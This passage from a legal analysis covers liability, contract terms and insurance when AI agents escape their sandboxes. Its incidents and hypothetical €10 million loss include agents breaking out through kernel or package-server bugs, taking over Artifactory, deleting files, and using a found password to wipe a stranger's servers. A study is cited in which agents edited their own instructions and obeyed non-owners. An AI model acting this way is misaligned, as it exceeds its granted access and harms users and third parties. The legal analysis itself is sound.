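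A deployer can also be liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. It may then recover the money and its legal costs from the developer, but this right may be worth very little because the developer usually cannot pay or cannot be sued.

The ban on waivers would be more useful to customers. Developers could not use contracts with deployers, or terms and conditions, to waive rights or "unreasonably" limit liability. A customer could challenge a cap like the one in Delta's contract with CrowdStrike if the product counted as AI. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* describes the ban as covering contracts between developers and deployers and contracts with consumers. It does not mention contracts between a vendor and its component suppliers, which could presumably still cap what the vendor recovers.

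The bill defines harm to include financial injury, which would remove a major obstacle for claimants. But it is unclear whether a company like Hugging Face could sue under it. The section headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", while the section on who may sue lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. OpenAI could also argue that it never sold or distributed its research model, since the tests for a design defect and for strict liability both apply to the product at the time of sale or distribution.

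If Congress passed the bill, it would apply to any lawsuit filed afterwards, even over earlier harm. A Cowork user who lost files in July 2026 could therefore sue under it. The National Law Review warns that this raises due process and fairness concerns, because developers could not have planned for rules that did not yet exist.

PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* lists the bill as still with the Senate Judiciary Committee. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and its supporters would then have to reintroduce it. Durbin is retiring from the Senate at the same time.

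Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a rival bill also from 2025, would instead protect AI developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products, provided the developers publish information about their models. It would do little for an office worker whose agent escapes.

Federal preemption, where a national law overrides state laws, could matter more than either bill. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump revived the idea of a single national framework in an executive order that December. The wording of any such law would be crucial because most claims over an escaped agent depend on state law. The AI LEAD Act would let states keep or adopt stronger protections.

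### Objections and replies

One objection to software liability is that it would slow down releases. Techdirt's *Move Over, Software Developers* argues that lawsuits are more heavy-handed than regulation, because many plaintiffs and courts would interpret the rules differently, and that litigation has already destroyed innovative companies. A vendor that fears a lawsuit over a bad patch might also test patches for longer, leaving its customers exposed in the meantime.

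Some delay would probably be worthwhile, given the harm that CrowdStrike's faulty update did to its customers. A badly written law could instead make companies patch too quickly. Musser warns that a company liable only for vulnerabilities would have a reason to rush out a patch that fixed one but broke something else. According to a lawsuit by Intel's customers, its patch for a processor vulnerability slowed some devices by up to 50%. A duty of reasonable care that covered harm from both vulnerabilities and patches would let a company weigh one against the other. A vendor can also often tighten a setting to reduce the risk while it tests the patch.

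Another objection is that courts cannot judge code. Steven Lipner, who helped create Microsoft's secure development process, points out in Lawfare that nine of the weaknesses on MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses are design problems. Developers may understand the relevant security principles but still struggle to apply them. Dempsey's minimum standard would be unfair if it treated all such mistakes as easy to avoid.

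Schneier replies that courts already handle car accidents involving several drivers, bad roads and faulty vehicles, and food poisoning cases involving several suppliers and cooks. Courts do not need to understand everything perfectly to divide responsibility. Configuration choices should also be easier to judge than code. A judge can understand, for example, that a user chose one folder but the agent got access to the whole disk.

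The worry that volunteers would stop publishing code is better founded, and the best answer is to exempt them, as the EU has done. Hamin and colleagues add that liability could discourage security fixes, and that courts would be unsure whom to hold liable when a project has hundreds of contributors. Only nine of the works they reviewed discussed open-source liability, and none supported it. Choi has since proposed some liability for open-source developers, but acknowledges that this position is unusual.

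Others think contracts are enough, because a business can negotiate a warranty or pay for a safer product, and the two sides often know their risks better than a court does. But Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* notes that consumers have little or no power to negotiate software terms that disclaim all liability, and strangers like the sister have no contract.

The hardest objection to answer is that liability could bankrupt useful companies. Musser (2025) explains in *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software* that one flaw can reach every customer at once and also cause losses for those customers' own customers. The failure of a large supplier could make things worse, since four companies hold more than half the market for the kind of security software CrowdStrike sells.

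The Solarium Commission would have capped damages at 15% of the company's annual revenue. If the cap applied to each lawsuit separately, claims from 425 corporate customers could total 6,375% of revenue. A single cap for all claims would encourage victims to rush to court, because the first to win could use up the money. Musser's most promising solution is to let a company that faces claims above the cap move them into one mandatory class action, where a court would divide the limited fund among all the victims. Many would still recover only part of their losses, but that also happens when a supplier goes bankrupt.

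### Proposals written for agents

*Law at the Speed of AI* suggests holding each company responsible for the layer it controls. AI agents make this harder because a layer may not have one controller. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran agents for two weeks and had 20 researchers test them. The agents could edit their own operating instructions, and some obeyed people who were not their owners. The model's maker, the owner and a stranger could all have influenced the same harmful action.

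*Law at the Speed of AI* also treats strict liability for deployers as an open question. It argues that such liability could discourage companies from using agents unless they have a practical way to manage and insure the risk. It proposes a registry that ties each agent to a legally responsible person, with automated checks on the agent's authority before it acts. The registry would help victims who do not know whom to sue, but it would not reveal an unknown bug. An agent that can escape its sandbox might also get around the checks.

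*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) proposes a simpler rule in response to the 2026 escapes. Under its "Downstream Principle", whoever relies on a component is responsible for that choice, because they could have refused the component or arranged a backup. Anthropic would be responsible for relying on the kernel to protect the whole disk, and OpenAI for relying on a package server to contain its agents. Suppliers would remain responsible for serious bugs, but their terms of use would pass other risks to whoever used the component.

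The rule suits both cases fairly well, since the two vendors knew what their sandboxes were meant to protect. But applied to everyone in the chain, it also places responsibility on the office worker, who Burgess says has the final responsibility for choosing to use the service. She cannot inspect a kernel or arrange a second one. The rule could also weaken suppliers' reasons to look for bugs. In the example with 2,000 products, a law that made only the vendors act would cost €62 million a year more than one that also persuaded the supplier to search its code.

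## How one loss would be divided between vendor, supplier and insurer

Until lawmakers adopt one of these proposals, who ends up paying for an escape will depend largely on contracts. A disclaimer rules out liability, and a cap limits it to a set sum. An indemnity is a promise to cover claims that outsiders bring against the other party. These clauses cannot stop someone outside the contract, like the studio owner's sister, from suing, but they can determine how much a vendor recovers after paying her.

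### Open-source licences

The Linux kernel developers publish their code under version 2 of the GNU General Public License, which provides no warranty "because the program is licensed free of charge", except where the law requires one. A separate clause excludes damages, including those for lost data. A vendor that builds its sandbox on Linux accepts these terms and will normally have no contractual claim over a kernel bug.

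The Apache License 2.0, another common licence, goes further. A vendor may give its customers a warranty, but only on its own behalf, and it must indemnify the code's contributors against any claims that result. A vendor that promises customers a secure sandbox therefore cannot bind the volunteers who wrote the code to that promise.

Disclaimers have limits. German lawyers often compare free software to a gift, and the giver of a gift remains liable for gross negligence. But suing a volunteer would rarely be worth the legal fees.

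### What agent vendors promise

Anthropic's consumer terms cover Cowork on the Free, Pro and Max plans, according to its *Trust & Compliance Center*. Under the *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), the user is responsible for "all Actions", meaning what the agent does on the user's behalf. A user could argue that an escape from the agent's folder was not on their behalf because nobody asked for it. The terms also warn users not to rely on actions without independently checking them, which would have been difficult with Cowork because its activity did not appear in audit logs.

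These terms cap a consumer's recovery at $100 or six months' fees, whichever is higher, so someone paying $20 a month could recover up to $120. The user also agrees to indemnify Anthropic against claims arising from the agent's actions. Read literally, this clause might require an office worker to reimburse Anthropic if her agent damaged a stranger's server. A court would probably resist that reading, especially if Anthropic's own carelessness had caused the escape. In the EU, the Product Liability Directive overrides the cap for the losses it covers.

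For open-source parts of the software, the open-source licence prevails if it conflicts with Anthropic's terms. Anthropic might therefore cite the Linux licence if a customer complained about the kernel, but that would not help it with a complaint about the shared disk.

Business customers get somewhat different terms. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* provide the service "as is", exclude compensation for lost data and profits, and cap other compensation at the customer's fees for the previous 12 months. The cap expressly applies to negligence and strict product liability, as far as the law allows. Anthropic promises to defend customers against claims of intellectual property infringement, but makes no similar promise about escapes.

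OpenAI's business agreement of May 2025 has a similar cap. Unlike Anthropic's, it expressly exempts gross negligence and wilful misconduct from the cap, so a customer could recover more by proving that OpenAI had ignored clear warnings. OpenAI also warrants that its services will work largely as its documentation describes. If the documentation described a sandbox that limited the agent to one folder, and the agent reached files outside it, that might breach the warranty.

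Vendors accept even less liability for test versions, as Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* show:

| Terms | Most the vendor would pay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, individuals | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is higher |
| Anthropic, businesses | 12 months' fees |
| Anthropic, businesses using a test version | 12 months' fees or $1,000, whichever is lower |
| OpenAI, businesses | 12 months' payments, with exceptions |
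| OpenAI, businesses using a test version | Nothing |

Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, users decide what access to give an agent, "are responsible for actions they take", and must set appropriate limits and supervise the agent. Holding the customer responsible is reasonable when they tell an agent to buy the wrong printer. It is much less reasonable when the agent gets around the customer's limits by using a bug that neither the customer nor OpenAI knew about.

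These contracts can also protect upstream suppliers. The liability cap in Anthropic's commercial terms covers its "licensors", and its consumer terms extend their disclaimers to its licensors and service providers. A company that licenses a library to Anthropic might therefore be able to invoke Anthropic's cap against a customer it has never dealt with.

Customers can challenge some of these limits. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury. Courts are more willing to enforce a cap that businesses have agreed on liability for ordinary carelessness, and few escapes will involve worse conduct.

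### What a component supplier promises

JFrog's standard agreement for customers who run its software on their own systems shows how a supplier can prepare for a dispute about an escape (JFrog, 2024, last updated December 2025). Large customers often negotiate their own terms, however, and neither JFrog nor OpenAI has published the contract under which OpenAI used Artifactory.

The customer must control who can use the software and "monitor and ensure" that nobody uses it without permission. It must also keep its version reasonably current, and JFrog accepts no liability under its warranty for a version more than 18 months old. Connections to other companies' software are at the customer's "sole risk and responsibility".

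The customer also must not let anyone "breach, bypass, or otherwise interfere with" the software's security features. If OpenAI had signed this version, its agents' takeover of Artifactory could have put OpenAI in breach of contract. OpenAI would reply that a supplier should not benefit from its own weak security. A court might agree, but JFrog would at least have a counterclaim to bargain with.

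JFrog also offers a test version of a server that connects AI agents to its platform. It comes "as is", without any warranty, and is not meant for production use. A vendor that builds a finished product on it would have little chance of passing a loss on to JFrog.

### Dividing €10 million

Suppose a German vendor sells an office agent in 2028. The agent's sandbox relies on a library from another supplier, and the vendor's default setting exposes each user's whole disk if the library fails. The agent finds a bug in the library, escapes the sandbox on many computers, and deletes private files. On one of them it also finds a saved password and uses it to wipe the servers of a hosting company that has no contract with the vendor.

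The private users lose €2 million in ways that the Product Liability Directive covers. The hosting company loses €8 million and can sue under German negligence law, because the agent damaged data on servers the company owned. A court attributes 70% of the harm to the vendor's setting and 30% to the library's bug. The vendor pays all the victims and then tries to recover part of the money.

| Supplier | Repays | Vendor bears | Legal assumption |
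|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer project | €0 | €10 million | The Directive exempts the project, and its licence validly disclaims all other liability |
| Small firm with a full waiver | €0 | €10 million | The waiver is valid and covers both the users' and the company's losses |
| Large supplier without a cap | €3 million | €7 million | The supplier is liable to the users and the hosting company |
| Large supplier with a cap of €120,000 | €120,000 | €9.88 million | The cap is valid and covers every claim for recourse |

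The volunteers and the small firm repay the same amount, but only the small firm could have faced a claim from the users. The firm also needs a waiver that covers more than losses under the Directive. The Directive's rule on waivers concerns recourse for those losses, which here are the users' €2 million. If the contract waived only that recourse, the vendor could still seek 30% of the hosting company's loss from the firm. The firm would then owe €2.4 million, which would probably bankrupt it.

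The large supplier's €3 million consists of €600,000 for the users and €2.4 million for the hosting company. The vendor can recover the €600,000 if the library was defective, but to recover the €2.4 million it must show that the supplier was careless or broke their contract. If the supplier had tested the library thoroughly and still missed a zero-day, it might repay only the €600,000, and the vendor would bear €9.4 million.

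A cap of €120,000 could equal a year of fees at €10,000 a month. Under that cap, the supplier pays 1.2% of a loss for which the court held it 30% responsible. Delta's dispute with CrowdStrike involves a similar gap between the harm and the cap.

The vendor would have two good arguments against the cap. First, the Directive expressly allows only micro and small software suppliers to agree to a waiver, which may imply that a large supplier cannot use a low cap to nearly the same effect. If a court agreed, the supplier would owe €600,000 for the users plus the capped €120,000, and the vendor would bear €9.28 million. Second, German courts often refuse to enforce low caps in standard terms, even between businesses. The supplier would be safer with an individually negotiated cap or a contract under another country's law. Anthropic's commercial terms, for instance, apply Irish law to customers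 in the European Economic Area.

If the supplier is an AI lab whose model powers the agent, the contract may instead require the vendor to compensate the supplier. Under OpenAI's agreement, business customers indemnify OpenAI against outsiders' claims related to the applications they build, and the agreement's liability cap does not apply to indemnities. If the private users sued the lab first and collected €2 million, a lab with similar terms could try to recover all of it from the vendor, including the 30% attributed to its own model. The vendor would probably argue that such a broad indemnity in standard terms is unfair.

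### If the vendor is insolvent

If the vendor goes bankrupt before paying anyone, the waiver and the cap no longer give the suppliers much protection, because they do not bind the victims. The users can demand their full €2 million from the small firm or either of the large suppliers. The hosting company can also demand its full €8 million from a careless supplier, since German law makes each party jointly responsible for such damage liable for all of it.

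A supplier that expected to pay no more than €120,000 could therefore owe €10 million. It could claim the vendor's 70% share in the insolvency, but would probably recover only a small fraction of it. A supplier that was not careless would still owe the users €2 million, but would owe the hosting company nothing.

With the volunteer project, the victims would probably bear almost the whole loss. The Directive allows member states to compensate people who cannot collect from an insolvent company, but does not require them to set up a fund. The victims' best hope may be the vendor's liability insurance. If the policy covers the escape, German law gives them priority over the vendor's other creditors for the payout.

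### If the deployer chose the unsafe setting

Now suppose the vendor is solvent and ships the agent with access to only one folder. An employer installs it on laptops that its staff also use privately, and switches on access to the whole disk. The court attributes 70% of the harm to the employer and 30% to the library's bug.

Under the Directive, the vendor would owe the private users the full €2 million despite the employer's mistake. If the supplier were large and its liability uncapped, the vendor could recover €600,000 from it. To recover the remaining €1.4 million, the vendor would have to claim against the employer under their contract or national law, because the Directive does not make an employer liable for merely using an agent.

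The hosting company would sue the employer, which could recover up to €2.4 million from a careless supplier. The employer could therefore bear €7 million, a loss that a large company might survive but a photo studio would not.

The court would first have to decide whether the employer made a real choice. If the vendor described the setting as "recommended for best results", most of the 70% should probably stay with the vendor. If the vendor clearly explained the danger and required an administrator's approval, the employer would have little excuse. A clause making customers responsible for an agent's access would help the vendor only against the customer that agreed to it.

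### If the hacked company shares the fault

In another version, the vendor chose the unsafe setting, but the hosting company had ignored alerts for a weekend. The court holds the hosting company 20% responsible for its own loss and divides the other 80% between the vendor and the supplier in the same proportion as before. The vendor therefore bears 56% of the hosting company's loss and the supplier 24%.

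The hosting company now collects €6.4 million and bears €1.6 million. The private users still collect their full €2 million, since the hosting company had nothing to do with their loss. The vendor therefore pays €8.4 million. If the supplier is a large company with no cap on its liability, the vendor recovers €2.52 million from it and bears €5.88 million. If the supplier is a volunteer project, the vendor bears the entire €8.4 million.

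Where the lawsuit is filed can matter more than these percentages. In Virginia and a few other US states, a victim who was even slightly careless may recover nothing in a negligence claim. Ignoring the alerts that weekend could then cost the hosting company €8 million instead of €1.6 million.

### What general liability insurance covers

Businesses commonly buy general liability insurance against claims for injury and property damage. Many US insurers use standard forms from the data company Verisk, which added optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest exclusion removes coverage for injury and damage arising from AI that creates content such as text or code. It would probably apply to harm from an agent built on a language model, even if the harm also required a bug in ordinary software.

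Some insurers have written broader exclusions. W. R. Berkley drafted one for policies such as directors' and professional liability insurance that applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. A vendor whose policy has this exclusion could hardly avoid it by arguing that the component's bug was the real cause, because the claim would still involve the use of an AI agent.

However, the new exclusions may make less difference when an agent escapes than in other accidents. Standard US general liability forms have long excluded electronic data from tangible property, so an insurer might not have paid for deleted files anyway. The exclusions matter more if an escaped agent damages a machine or injures somebody.

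### Cyber cover

Cyber insurance suits these losses better. It usually covers lost income and the work of investigating a break-in and restoring data, and it often covers claims by others whose data was exposed. An escaped agent would look much like any other intruder to the hosting company's insurer. After paying, the insurer could try to recover the money from the vendor and the supplier, as one insurer is trying to do from Progress Software over MOVEit.

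Insurance cover is less clear when a business's own agent deletes its files. Cyber policies often require unauthorised access or a security failure, but the business gave the agent permission to run. The business could argue that this permission did not extend beyond the sandbox. In 2024, the insurer Coalition tried to reduce this uncertainty by adding wording that expressly covers security failures caused by AI.

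An insurer may also pay less if the loss came from a known bug. Chubb has offered terms that give customers 45 days to patch a catalogued vulnerability, after which they bear a growing share of any resulting loss. The kernel bug behind the Cowork escape entered the public catalogue on 16 June, so that period would have ended on 31 July. Under such terms, a business that ran Cowork locally might have lost part of its cover in August, even though only Anthropic could supply the patch.

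### Specialist AI policies

Several companies now sell insurance specifically for AI. Munich Re has covered poor performance by AI systems since 2018. Armilla, which works with insurers at Lloyd's of London, introduced a policy in 2025 that covers losses and legal claims when an AI system doesn't work as expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded around the same time, combines insurance for agents with a security standard and tests.

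Unlike a general policy, such tests could encourage safer settings. An insurer that found a whole disk exposed could charge more or refuse cover until the vendor changed the setting. This would bring the vendor's costs closer to those the cheapest-preventer test would assign it.

A vendor should still check for gaps between its policies. After an escape, its cyber insurer might classify the loss as an AI failure, while its AI insurer might attribute it to an ordinary software bug. Either argument could be plausible, since the loss required both the failure and the bug. A policy that expressly covers harm from third-party components would reduce the risk that neither insurer pays.

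Assume now that the German vendor has a policy that covers the escape up to €5 million, with no deductible. German law generally lets a policyholder recover its uninsured loss from others before its insurer takes a share. In the original example, the €10 million would then divide like this:

| Supplier | Supplier pays | Insurer pays | Vendor pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer project, or small firm with a waiver | €0 | €5 million | €5 million |
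| Large supplier without a cap | €3 million | €5 million | €2 million |
| Large supplier with a cap | €120,000 | €5 million | €4.88 million |

If an AI exclusion applied, the insurer would pay nothing and the earlier figures would apply to the vendor. An insurer that does pay can generally recover only what the vendor could have recovered, so a waiver or low cap in the vendor's supplier contracts reduces its chances of getting money back. The insurer therefore has good reason to read those contracts before setting a price.

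Insurers worry most that one mistake could affect many customers at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company using a faulty agent, but not thousands of losses from one AI provider's mistake. A bug in a kernel shared by many vendors could have the same effect even if they used different models.

### What AI companies tell investors

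In its prospectus, which must disclose risks to investors, Anthropic warns that customers and users could bring claims over the actions of rogue agents and that the legal framework is uncertain, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026). Its agents can have deep access to customers' systems and run for days at a time.

Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that Anthropic also doubts whether its contractual caps would be "enforceable or adequate" against such claims. Its commercial terms describe the same caps as an "essential basis of the bargain" with customers. A company can consistently rely on a cap while admitting that a court may reject it. But investors should not treat 12 months of fees as the most an escape could cost, particularly when the victims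 are EU consumers or people outside the contract.

Anthropic lists several other unsettled issues, including whether an agent's actions count as a product or a service and whether those actions can legally bind the deployer. For example, if an agent accepts a supplier's terms during a task, its user may not know whether the liability cap in those terms applies.

According to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026), the public version of Anthropic's filing, from 26 October, devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to them. The difference is weak evidence that Anthropic's products are more dangerous, because companies can be sued for leaving out an important risk and their lawyers therefore tend to include everything. For the same reason, a court should not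 read the warnings as an admission of fault.

Anthropic's warnings to investors could still hurt it in a negligence case. If Anthropic argued that an escape was unforeseeable, a claimant could quote its statement that increasingly autonomous AI systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Anthropic could fairly reply that a general warning about AI is weak evidence that it could have foreseen a particular bug or setting.

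US regulators have given investors only a rough idea of who might pay. Free Press Journal reports that in September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, rejected the idea that agents "break loose" on their own and suggested that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct them. He also asked whether an innocent user should be responsible when a tool behaves unexpectedly. The reported remarks do not mention the suppliers of the software that agents run on.
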